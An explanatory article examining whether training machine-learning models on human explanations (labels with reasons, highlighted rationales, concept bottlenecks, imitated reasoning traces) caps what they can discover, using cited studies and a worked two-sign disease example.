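# Whether human-supplied explanations limit what machine learning can discover about a domain

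## How human explanations are used to train models

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. In the most common form, supervised learning, each example pairs an input (an x-ray, a loan application, a sentence) with the right answer, or label, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The resulting program is called a model. A radiologist who grades an x-ray could also tell a trainee why it deserves that grade, and since the early 2000s researchers have tried adding such reasons to the training data. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) lists the usual reasons for doing this with models that process language. A model can often learn more from fewer examples, it is less likely to fit accidental patterns, and the people who supply the feedback want to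 give more than labels.

An explanation here is a stated reason for an answer, given by a person or a model. People explain a domain using the concepts they already have. A concept is a unit of knowledge that a learner can use to solve a task and pass on to another learner. If radiologists have overlooked a sign of some disease, their explanations won't mention it, and a model that learns from those explanations may overlook it too. Some people expect the experts' concepts to limit what the model can find. Others think that explanations guide learning without ruling anything out, or that they mostly shape the reasons a model gives and have little effect on what it learns. Part of the disagreement arises because "training on explanations" covers at least four procedures, which constrain a model in different places.

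### What an explanation might limit

An explanation could limit what a model represents, how well it performs, or what it can express in its output. These limits are easy to confuse, but each needs separate evidence.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and the pattern by which they encode information about the input is its representation. To find out whether a network represents some concept, researchers often fit a probe, a small and usually linear model that tries to predict the concept from the activations. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to grade knee arthritis from x-rays, using only the grades as labels, and then probed it for ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint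 space. The probes' predictions correlated with the radiologists' own readings at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for networks whose training data included the signs. The first network had therefore learned a fair amount about the signs without being given them in training.

Performance is how often the answers are right on new cases. It can fall short even where the representation is rich, because information in the activations need not reach the answer. (Koh and colleagues make this point about their own probes: a successful probe shows that the information is present, and leaves open whether the model's answer depends on it.)

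A model whose reasons come from a fixed list can output only the reasons on that list, regardless of what happens in its activations or how accurate its answers are.

### A constructed example with two signs

In an invented example, a patient has a disease whenever they have sign *a*, sign *b*, or both. The signs are independent, and each occurs in half of all patients. A scan can detect both signs. The training data correctly record who has the disease, but the experts know only about *a*.

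There are four kinds of patient, each a quarter of the total.

| Signs in the scan | Disease | Best answer from *a* alone | Free model's answer | Reason available from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | yes | yes | yes | "*a* present" |
| *a* only | yes | yes | yes | "*a* present" |
| *b* only | yes | a coin toss | yes | "*a* absent" |
| neither | no | a coin toss | no | "*a* absent" |

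The first model must base its answer on *a* alone. When *a* is present, the patient certainly has the disease, so the model is always right. When *a* is absent, half of those patients still have the disease, and the model cannot separate them from the healthy ones. Its accuracy is therefore at most ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75 percent, the same as answering "disease" for everybody, since three quarters of the patients are ill. The experts' sign does not improve accuracy here, but it does give certainty about half of the patients.

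A free model, which is trained on whole scans and their diagnoses, can reach 100 percent accuracy. So can a model with separate outputs for the diagnosis and a reason, as long as the reason does not feed into the diagnosis. But the second model can output only two reasons. For the patients with *b* alone, a quarter of the total, it correctly outputs "disease" but gives "*a* absent" as the reason. This explanation is unfaithful because the diagnosis depended on *b*. The model's activations must carry information about *b* for it to diagnose every patient correctly, so the restricted set of reasons limits only its explanations.

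The model that must go through *a* is hard to classify because its accuracy and the reasons it can use are both limited, yet the layers before the bottleneck may still encode *b*. This is particularly likely if the network had already learned general image features from other data. The information about *b* would then be present in the network but unable to affect the answer.

### The explanation as a second label

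The most direct way to use human explanations is to train a model to predict them along with the labels. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), an IBM Research paper whose title stands for "Teaching Explanations for Decisions", starts with the example of training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the officer a series of applications and, for each one, gives the right action (approve or reject) and a reason such as "insufficient salary". In time the officer decides alone and gives reasons of the same kind. TED trains a model in the same way, by adding an explanation E to the usual input X and label Y in each training example. The model learns to predict Y and E together.

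The simplest version needs no new algorithm because it merges each answer with its reason into a single class. If doctors recommend treatment A to some patients for reason 1 and to others for reason 2, an ordinary classifier learns to predict the classes A1 and A2, and a decoding step splits each prediction back into treatment and reason. The method is very general because the algorithm uses only an identifier for each explanation, so the explanation can be a number, a sentence or a picture. But this also means that the classifier can connect the reason "insufficient salary" to the salary field of an application only through correlations it learns in training.

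Hind and colleagues acknowledge that TED "does not create any new explanations". They count this as an advantage, because an auditor can get a complete list of the reasons for which the system will ever refuse a loan. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018), an earlier preprint from the same group, defines an explanation as information beyond the output that a person can use to verify the output. On this account, the method aims to reproduce a human user's reasoning and does not try to probe the model's own.

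Adding reasons to the training data improved accuracy in both tests. In the first, a small network learned to choose moves in noughts and crosses from 4,520 positions, with four possible reasons for a move: it wins, blocks, threatens, or takes an empty square. The accuracy of the moves rose from 96.5 to 97.4 percent, and the network got both move and reason right 96.3 percent of the time. The second test used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, labelled by whether the borrower later fell seriously behind on payments. Accuracy rose from 99.2 to 99.6 percent, and the reasons were right in 99.4 percent of cases.

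Those figures cannot show whether explanations limit a learner, though, because of how the group built the data. In noughts and crosses, the same four rules generated both the moves and the reasons, so there was nothing to find beyond the rules. In the loan test, the reasons came from two short rules that predicted actual repayment with only 72 percent accuracy. TED requires every reason to agree with its label, so wherever a borrower's actual outcome contradicted the rules, Hind and colleagues changed the label to match the rules.

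In the two-sign case, the same repair would make correct labels wrong. An expert who knows only *a* cannot explain why a patient with *b* alone is ill, so making the label consistent with the expert's reason means relabeling that patient as healthy. A model can then score 100 percent on the corrected labels while being right about the real disease 75 percent of the time. This can happen even if the network has no narrow point, because the model learns the experts' mistakes from the labels.

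Without such corrections, a second output looks much less restrictive. In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) trained a network with shared early layers and separate outputs for answers and explanations. Training minimised the error on the answers plus λ times the error on the explanations. On photographs of skin lesions, the answer was one of three diagnoses, and the explanation was one of 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted lesions that looked alike. A network trained on the diagnoses alone got 70.5 percent of them right. With the explanation output added, nine settings of λ gave between 63.3 and 71.5 percent, and only one beat the plain network, by six images in a test set of 600. Accuracy was lowest at the heaviest weight on the explanations, as one would expect if the two tasks compete for the shared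 layers, although a single run of settings is weak evidence for this. The researchers reached 73.3 percent by instead training the network to give lesions from the same group similar activations, then diagnosing each new lesion from its nearest neighbours. This suggests that even a non-expert's groupings contained useful information.

### Marking the parts that matter

A rationale is an explanation in the form of a mark on the input. An annotator highlights the words that make a film review positive, or draws an outline around the object that an image classifier should be looking at. Hartmann and Sonntag describe the usual way of training on such marks. The training procedure computes an attribution for every part of the input, a score for how strongly that part influenced the answer, and adds a penalty for the distance between the model's scores and the human marks:

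total loss = error on the answer + λ × distance between the model's attributions and the rationale.

Highlights can show which parts of an input matter but not why, so they leave out background knowledge and causal mechanisms. One of the survey's examples is a quiz question about a basketball with a hole in it, with the written explanation "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it". Highlighting the question could not convey this fact, because the question doesn't state it.

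With a heavy enough penalty, a rationale could cut a model off from evidence that the annotators did not mark. In the two-sign case they would outline *a*, and the penalty would discourage any use of the region where *b* appears. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how strong this effect is in practice, using pictures of clothing pasted on to photographic backgrounds. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of garment up to 95 percent of the time, and used the outline of the garment as the rationale. They then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the type of garment. Penalties on the attributions changed the attribution maps much more than the models' behaviour, improving agreement with the outlines by as much as 14 percentage points on average but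 accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

Dembinsky and colleagues got better results by changing the input. When they trained the model on views that showed only the garment, average accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points. The gains were clearest where the outline could separate the garment from the shortcut. A colour cast over the whole picture was harder to remove because it stays on the garment when the background is removed.

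Despite these gains, accuracy often stayed flat or fell on test images where the shortcut still held. Dembinsky and colleagues rightly don't call this a failure, because they had planted the shortcut themselves and knew it was worthless. But the result matters for discovery, because the training procedure cannot distinguish a coloured square that happens to go with boots from an unrecognised sign that really goes with a disease. Both are evidence outside the outline that helps to predict the label. Any method that reliably suppresses the first will tend to suppress the second, and only the annotators' judgement separates them.

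Results for text are even less consistent. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) used six datasets with the important words in each text marked, and trained four small language models to match their attention weights (which set how much each word contributes to the processing of the others) to the marks. The effects varied by task and by model. One model, BERT, benefited when the test texts came from different topics than the training texts. Kamp and colleagues also compared each model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the marked words alone, and BERT was generally more confident on the full text. This suggests that the unmarked words contributed too, though isolated words are an odd input, which could itself lower a model's confidence.

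### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a prediction to pass through a fixed list of named human concepts. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where the network g turns the input x into a score for each concept, and f, usually a much smaller network, computes the answer only from those scores. Experts have to label the concepts in the training data, but the model predicts them itself at test time.

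This approach is appealing because it gives people control over the model's predictions. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that score and the model will update the grade. In simulations on the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks can compete with ordinary networks on accuracy. On the x-rays, their best versions had a slightly lower error (0.418 against 0.441), and one of them needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. But this task favours bottlenecks, because radiologists assign the grade that the model had to predict by looking at the same signs that make up the list of concepts. The list is therefore unlikely to omit much that predicts the grade. It might well have been incomplete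 if the target had been, for example, which patients would be in pain five years later.

Their other task was to identify which of 200 species a photographed bird belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts. An ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5 percent, and the three kinds of bottleneck had error rates between 19.9 and 24.3 percent. The best bottleneck was the kind whose training can shift the concept scores away from their human meaning when that improves the answer. This allows leakage, where the scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the same attributes as a side task, so that the concepts influenced its activations but the answer did not have to depend on them. It had the lowest error rate, 16.2 percent. Using the human concepts as a side task thus improved accuracy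 a little, while forcing the prediction to pass through them reduced it a little, which is about as close as real data come to the two-sign comparison.

Restricting a model to human-supplied concepts sometimes helps. Koh and colleagues trained models on images that paired each bird species with one kind of background, then reshuffled the pairs for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the concept bottleneck models misclassified between 48 and 50 percent. Attributes such as wing colour recur across many species, and therefore across many backgrounds, so the concept scores depended less on the background.

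How much a model loses under this method generally depends on the list of concepts, and good lists are hard to find. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real datasets have concept labels. Some developers now use other AI models to generate the labels, but these versions are still less accurate than standard image models, according to *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026). In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) call choosing a concept set for a given dataset an open problem and object that fixed sets restrict discovery. They instead have a model describe each image in free prose and train a classifier on the description alone. This loosens the restriction of a fixed list, but the classifier can still use only what the description expresses in human language.

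Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, work out what a missing concept costs, under the simplifying assumptions that concepts follow bell-shaped distributions and combine linearly. The best accuracy that anyone can get from the known concepts is

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arctan √(S/N).

S is the strength of the signal in the known concepts, including any signal from the unknown concepts that can be predicted from them through correlation. N is the rest of the unknown signal plus random noise in the labels. Accuracy approaches 100 percent as N approaches zero, is 75 percent when N equals S, and falls toward 50 percent as N becomes much larger than S. In the two-sign case, the signs are independent, so *a* gives no information about *b*. Real signs of a disease tend to occur together, so a model restricted to the known ones recovers part of the unknown signal.

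Correlations between concepts can also make a model less accurate. Parisini and colleagues use the term "frustration" for cases where an unknown concept's correlations with the known concepts contradict the known concepts' correlations with each other. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller assumes that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but diving into the ocean shortens both distances because it changes depth, the concept the traveller is missing. Across 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the unknown concepts conflicted with the known ones in this way than when they reinforced them. Unrestricted networks showed no significant difference, so the task itself had not become harder.

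Koh and colleagues discuss a remedy, which is to add a side channel that connects the input directly to the answer. In the two-sign case, this would bring accuracy back to 100 percent. It would also weaken the control the bottleneck was meant to provide, because a radiologist who corrects one concept could no longer be sure that the same information is not reaching the answer through the side channel.

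### Imitating written reasoning

Large language models have made it practical to train on a more ambitious kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is a solution to a problem written out step by step. These models are networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so they can learn from a trace as readily as from any other text. Developers collect problems with traces that people have written, then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce example outputs. At each position in a trace, this training raises the probability of the token that the human wrote next, given the problem and the trace so far.

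Earlier methods for learning from free-text explanations, surveyed by Hartmann and Sonntag, include two designs. One trains a model to write explanations as a side task, much as TED does with a fixed set of explanations. The other, "explain and predict", has one component write an explanation and a second derive the answer from that explanation alone, which makes the explanation a bottleneck. A modern language model falls between the two. Its answer comes after the reasoning trace and can depend on it, but the original problem remains in the input, so by default the model has a side channel that bypasses the trace.

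Imitating human solutions could restrict a model's reasoning steps more than its representation of the domain. The representation need not narrow much, since the model has usually trained on an enormous amount of other text before it sees the first solution. But supervised fine-tuning penalises any departure from the human solution, including one that would have reached the right answer by a better route.

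The choice of traces may matter more than the imitation itself. In the two-sign case, suppose experts write out their reasoning for each patient, and a developer applies the seemingly sensible filter of keeping only traces that reach the correct diagnosis. Experts who reason from *a* conclude that patients with *b* alone are healthy, so the filter removes exactly those patients. Among the remaining patients, everyone with *a* is ill and everyone without it is well, so nothing in the data indicates that *b* matters. If the experts were instead shown the correct diagnosis and wrote a strained argument for it, the patients with *b* alone would stay in the data. The model could then learn from the diagnoses that *b* matters, but it could also learn from the traces to produce strained arguments.

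Reinforcement learning instead rewards results, without showing the model how to reach them. The model writes its own trace and answer, a checker scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the model correctly answers "disease" for a patient with *b* alone, it gets the reward whatever the trace contains. But the model must sometimes produce that answer before any reward can reinforce it, and a model just trained to imitate experts who never gave it may do so very rarely. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so limits from the human traces can carry over. They can also leave out the human traces and start with reinforcement learning, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in one of the experiments behind its model DeepSeek-R1.

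## The view that human explanations cap what a model can find

DeepSeek left human reasoning traces out of that experiment because it suspected they would hold the model back. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the work, a model that has to replicate human thought is "inherently capped" by the examples it copies, and cannot explore better ways of reasoning that a person would not use. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from the logic of deduction, the mathematics of imitation, and how little experts can say about their own skill. These arguments have different gaps and imply different limits on what a model can find.

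### Deducing from an expert's theory

In the 1980s, some researchers built programs that learned from explanations in a much stricter sense than today's models do. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a general method. People write a theory of the domain as logical rules, and the program explains a single training example by using those rules to prove that the example belongs to the concept it is learning.

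In one of their examples, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with:

- a definition: *x* is safe to stack on *y* if *y* is not fragile or *x* is lighter than *y*;
- one example of a safe stack: a red box with volume 1 and density 0.1, standing on a blue end table;
- a theory: weight is volume times density, the object with the smaller weight is lighter, and an end table weighs 5 by default;
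- a requirement that the learned rule use only properties that are easy to check, such as volume and density.

The program first proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. It then works backwards through the proof to find general conditions under which every step would still hold, which gives the rule

if volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < 5 and *y* is an end table, then *x* is safe to stack on *y*.

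The colours are left out because no step of the proof used them. A program that learned by comparing examples would need to see many stacks before ruling out colour, and could never fully justify doing so.

But the program cannot learn anything that the theory leaves out. Suppose the blue end tables came from a bad batch and collapse under light boxes. No rule in the theory connects colour with strength, so colour will never appear in a proof, however many tables collapse. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that their method can only compile "the deductive consequences of its existing domain theory", and called its dependence on that theory a significant limitation.

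In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) questioned whether programs of this kind gain any knowledge. He used the computer scientist Allen Newell's idea of describing a system at the "knowledge level", which means ignoring how it works and treating it as an ideal reasoner that knows everything its information implies. By Dietterich's definition, a system learns at this level only if it comes to know something that its earlier knowledge did not imply.

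One of Dietterich's cases was LEX2, a program that practised solving integrals. LEX2 had the usual rules of integration from the start and, given unlimited time, could have solved by trying them in every order any problem those rules can solve. Practice taught it when each rule was worth trying, which made it faster but changed nothing at the knowledge level. Dietterich concluded that without outside input a deductive system "has no source of novelty".

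Chess shows how high this kind of cap can be. The rules of chess imply the best move in every position, so by Dietterich's definition a grandmaster who has studied for years knows no more than a beginner who has read the rules. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying" and suggested treating the grandmaster's store of familiar positions as a separate system that does gain knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues also used chess to defend their method, since working out what the rules imply is plainly hard and useful. A self-taught chess program that finds concepts unknown to grandmasters is still finding only what the rules imply.

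How much human explanations limit a model depends on which theory people supply. The rules of chess are complete and correct, but a chess coach's advice is neither. When the full theory is too complex, people use rough ones, such as Mitchell and colleagues' example that a king surrounded by many friendly pieces is not under threat. A program that deduced its moves only from such advice would miss any exceptions the coach forgot. Most expert explanations are more like the coach's advice than the rules, and Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a sufficient theory for most real tasks, such as predicting the weather or the stock market.

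The argument is sound for pure deduction, but modern neural networks learn by induction, guessing general rules from particular cases. Dietterich contrasts LEX2 with programs that learn this way. One of them, AQ11, produced rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. The rules did not follow logically from the examples, so they could have been wrong, but they could also contain something that nobody had told the program.

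An expert's theory can still limit what an inductive learner finds if the theory controls what the learner is given. This happened in the loan test of TED, where Hind and colleagues changed the labels to match two rules. It could also happen in UNIMEM, a hybrid program that Mitchell and colleagues discuss. UNIMEM searched the voting records of members of the US Congress for patterns, then tried to explain each pattern with a theory. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the explanations could help prune the patterns. Pruning would remove coincidences, but it would also remove any real pattern that the theory could not yet explain.

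### The best possible imitator

The argument from imitation applies much more directly to language models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model sees problems *x* with solutions *y* that experts wrote. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that an expert writes solution *y*, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model does. Training raises the score

score = average of log *q*(*y*|*x*), over problems and the experts' solutions to them.

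With enough data, this is equal to

score = −H(*p*) − KL(*p* ‖ *q*), averaged over problems.

H(*p*), the entropy, measures how much the experts' solutions vary, and the model cannot change it. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. The model therefore scores best when it reproduces the experts' probabilities exactly, including their mistakes, because the formula does not account for whether a solution is correct.

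Suppose experts get a type of problem right 70 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A model that matches them has an average log-likelihood on their answers of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61. A better model, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, scores 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or about −0.76. Training on the experts' answers would push the better model back towards 70 percent.

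Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, think in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities but "in isolation" probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from existing data, and a model that copies human reasoning may also copy its errors. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ways of thinking by running experiments, and they argue that a model will also need to test its assumptions against the world.

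Silver and Sutton's strongest phrase, an "impenetrable ceiling", refers to human ratings. Developers often train a model by having experts judge its outputs and rewarding the ones they prefer. This is reinforcement learning, so the model does not have to copy anyone, but it cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton would instead reward measured consequences. For example, a report from someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of whether it was good than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Ratings probably impose a higher ceiling than imitation does, since people can often recognise a good solution they would not have thought of, but that ceiling still comes from human judgement.

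In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) had already made a historical case against relying on human knowledge. He argues that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which "always helps in the short term", but that progress then levels off and a more general method using far more computation overtakes these programs. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. He finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

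This history is weaker evidence about explanations in training data than it may look, because Sutton's examples concern knowledge that researchers built into the design of a program. The speech and vision systems that replaced hand-built theories still needed human input, since they learned largely from recordings that people had transcribed and images that people had labelled. Sutton also grants that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". He argues that they do in practice, because they compete for researchers' time and because building in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

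The mathematics also has gaps, because a model that copies the experts' probabilities perfectly can outperform them if it always gives its most likely answer. In the example above, that answer is right every time, though each expert is right only 70 percent of the time. This works when most experts are right about each problem, but it doesn't help the model find something all the experts miss, such as sign *b* in the two-sign case.

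More importantly, the formula describes a model trained only by imitation. Silver and Sutton's own example of success, the mathematics program AlphaProof, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, checked by a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They present this as a success for learning from experience, which it is, but it also shows that the human examples a model starts with need not determine what it can eventually do.

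Could early imitation still limit what comes later? DeepSeek's reason for skipping it was more cautious than "inherently capped". The paper calls it a hypothesis that human reasoning patterns "may limit model exploration", and the company's training method shows how that could happen. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

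Training reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all 16 earn the same reward. Suppose only one unusual method solves a problem, and the model tries it 5 percent of the time. The chance that it appears at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. If imitating experts who never use the method has cut its probability to 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 1.6 percent. The model can still find the method, but it will need far more attempts.

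The training objective also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. If the reference were a fixed copy of a model trained on human traces, the penalty would keep pulling the learner back towards those traces. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could move further from its starting point over time. Whether imitation leaves a lasting limit therefore depends on settings that a developer can change, which is hard to reconcile with the word "inherently".

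Reinforcement learning on results also needs results that someone can check. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a set of reasoning puzzles for AI, published *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which welcomed DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without human traces, as removing "the human bottleneck". But the paper concluded that models can do without imitation only in domains with strong verification, and still need it to reason across a wider range of subjects. The bottleneck it describes is also mostly that people produce explanations slowly. More explanations would ease that, but would not help a model learn a concept that no expert has.

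### What experts leave unsaid

Both arguments so far put the cap at or above the experts' own level. It could be lower, because people cannot state everything they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what they cannot state tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to recognise a face without being able to explain it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little access to the processes behind their own judgements, and give plausible reasons in place of the real ones. If they are right, a learner that depends on experts' explanations gets an incomplete and partly mistaken account of their skill.

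In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, Newman, Wang and colleagues looked at what people write when asked for such explanations. They recruited 75 online workers and told them they were teaching a computer four concepts: crossroads, eating, nightstand and old. Each worker looked at five photos per concept, decided whether each photo showed it, and spent at least a minute explaining why. Of the resulting 1,500 explanations, 26 percent mentioned objects or attributes that were not in the photo.

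Much of that figure probably does not reflect invented reasons. Workers mentioned absent things more often when the photo did not show the target concept, and in those cases the mentions often make sense. One worker explained that some tables were not nightstands because they were not beside a bed and had no lamps on them. A more important problem is that in 40 percent of cases, the worker never explicitly connected the evidence to the concept. One, for instance, described a small table between two hotel beds without saying what that had to do with nightstands. Even so, more than half of the workers felt they had taught the computer each concept thoroughly.

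Newman and colleagues then tested how well the stated evidence could identify each concept. For each one, they took the five things that workers mentioned most often and searched for the logical combination that best picked out the concept in a collection of 108,077 labelled photos. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected photos that show the concept with the share of photos showing the concept that the rule selects, and equals 1 for a perfect rule. The best rule for nightstands, "lamp and bed", scored 0.48. The best rule for "old", "look or boat or picture", scored 0.08, and it included "boat" because one of the study's photos showed an old boat.

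The researchers also had a program choose the five things directly from the photo labels, without any explanations, and its rules scored poorly too, at 0.42 for nightstands and 0.16 for "old". Much of the failure must therefore come from reducing a visual concept to a few words joined by "and" and "or". The workers were also ordinary people describing everyday things, so the study is only indirect evidence about radiologists or chess masters.

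A model may learn from experts' answers what their explanations leave out. In a variant of the two-sign case, suppose that experts respond to sign *b* without noticing. They diagnose every patient correctly, but their explanations mention only *a*. A concept bottleneck built from those explanations would be right 75 percent of the time. A model trained on the scans and the experts' diagnoses could learn to use *b*, because the diagnoses reflect it. Explanations limit a model to less than the experts' own skill only when they replace the experts' answers, or when the model has to reach its answers through the explanations.

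### What the view predicts

If Sutton is right, explanations should help most when data and computation are scarce. As both grow, explanations should help less and eventually hurt performance. The knee x-ray model needing less data fits the first prediction, but a single task at a fixed scale cannot test the second.

If the imitation argument is right, models trained only to reproduce human solutions should level off near the ability of the people they copy, apart from gains from averaging out individual mistakes. Models rewarded for checkable results should surpass those people and sometimes use methods that people don't. Models rewarded for experts' approval should do worse than models rewarded for checkable results wherever the experts fail to recognise a better answer.

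Models that start with human traces and then learn from results are the hardest case for the view. If the traces impose a lasting cap, these models should stay behind models that never saw human solutions, however long training continues. But more attempts, or changes that encourage exploration, should close the gap if the traces only make some methods rare. DeepSeek's phrase "inherently capped" implies a lasting gap, while its hypothesis about exploration is compatible with a temporary one.

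The loss should also vary by domain, from small where the experts' concepts nearly determine the answer, as with the knee x-rays, to large where their theory is poor or much of their skill is tacit. The view would be hard to defend if models trained on human explanations regularly found structure that those explanations omit, and did so as readily as models trained without them.

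## The view that human explanations guide learning without capping it

DeepSeek suspected that human reasoning traces limit exploration, yet it began training its released model, DeepSeek-R1, on a small set of human-style traces. This makes sense if explanations mainly narrow down where a learner has to look. The learner then needs fewer examples and attempts, and later training on data or rewards can teach it what the explanations left out. Two short calculations show how much explanations can reduce the number of examples and attempts needed, and when later training can supply what they omit.

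### Fewer examples

Suppose 20 signs might matter for a disease, and a patient is ill if they have at least one of the signs that matter. Nobody knows which signs those are, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) candidate rules. A learner looks at *m* random patients and picks any rule that fits them all.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong for more than a fraction ε of patients. A bad rule fits one random patient with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of candidate rules and |H| is their number, the chance that any bad rule fits all the patients is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance under δ, it is enough to have

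m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 169 patients to be 95 percent sure of a rule that is at least 90 percent accurate. If a doctor explains that only five of the signs can matter, 2⁵ = 32 rules remain and 65 patients are enough. (These numbers are always sufficient, and a learner will often manage with fewer.)

The reduction in examples is much larger when the learner starts with fewer assumptions. If the disease could depend on the 20 signs in any way, there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ possible rules, and the formula gives about 7.3 million examples. Cutting the signs to five reduces that to 252.

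But the calculation assumes that the right rule is still in the set. If the doctor's five signs leave out one that matters, the learner has excluded the right rule, and no amount of data will recover it. An expert in the two-sign case who allows only rules about *a* makes this mistake. None of the remaining rules will fit all the patients, which is a warning, but in real data that can look just like noise.

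A safer approach is to keep all the rules but prefer the ones the doctor suggests. Each rule gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the learner picks the heaviest rule that fits the data. The same argument then works with ln|H| replaced by ln(1/w), where *w* is the weight of the right rule. Suppose the doctor's 32 rules share half the weight and the other half is spread evenly over the full million. If the doctor is right, the learner needs 72 patients, seven more than if it had trusted the doctor completely. If the doctor is wrong, it needs 176, seven more than if it had ignored the doctor, so a wrong explanation delays it only slightly.

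These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody can count the rules available to a large neural network in this way, but the distinction also applies to real methods. A concept bottleneck rules out every answer that its concepts cannot express, while a mild penalty for ignoring a rationale only makes some answers less preferred.

### When the labels can supply the rest

Hase and Bansal (2022), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, measured how much explanations help a model learn an artificial task. Each example was a list of 20 whole numbers, and the label depended on which of two particular numbers appeared more often. The first number in the list, the index, identified two pairs of numbers, and the second number determined which pair to compare. The explanation for a list with index 962 might be (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), where 80 and 40 are one pair and 17 and 27 are the other.

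The training set had 5,000 lists and 500 different explanations, each shared by ten lists. A small language model trained on only the lists and labels got about 62 percent of new cases right, where guessing would get 50. When the model could look up explanations from the training set, its accuracy rose above 98 percent. Without explanations, it reached only 87 percent even with ten times as many training examples.

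These explanations were also incomplete. The five numbers don't show that the task involves counting, or which of the two pairs to count. The model had to learn both from the labels, so it went modestly beyond its explanations.

Explanations did not reduce the amount of data needed when the labels were already informative enough. When there were only a few different explanations behind the 5,000 lists, the model did just as well without them. In the longer report that Hase and Bansal (2021) had published under the same title, looking up human explanations did not improve results on any of three real language datasets. They suggest that at least one of six conditions for success fails on those datasets. They also point out that a language model may already have learned what an explanation would add, or be able to infer it from the input. Such explanations would not save data, but they are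 also unlikely to limit what the model can learn.

### Explaining only the difficult cases

Experts can reduce the risk of ruling out the right answer by explaining individual cases and leaving the general theory to the learner. Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) proposed such a method in *Argument based machine learning*. Experts give reasons for only some of the training examples, whereas TED needs a reason for every one, and the learned rules that explain those examples must include the experts' reasons. If a forecaster says that it rained on a certain day because air pressure was low the day before, the rule that covers that day must mention low pressure. The rule can add other conditions, and there is no such requirement for days without an explanation.

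Možina (2009) developed the method in a doctoral thesis, also titled *Argument Based Machine Learning*, and added a procedure for choosing which cases to explain:

1. The program learns a set of rules from the data and any reasons it already has.
2. It finds an example that the rules fail to explain.
3. An expert gives reasons for the correct answer in that one case.
4. The program learns again, and the cycle repeats.

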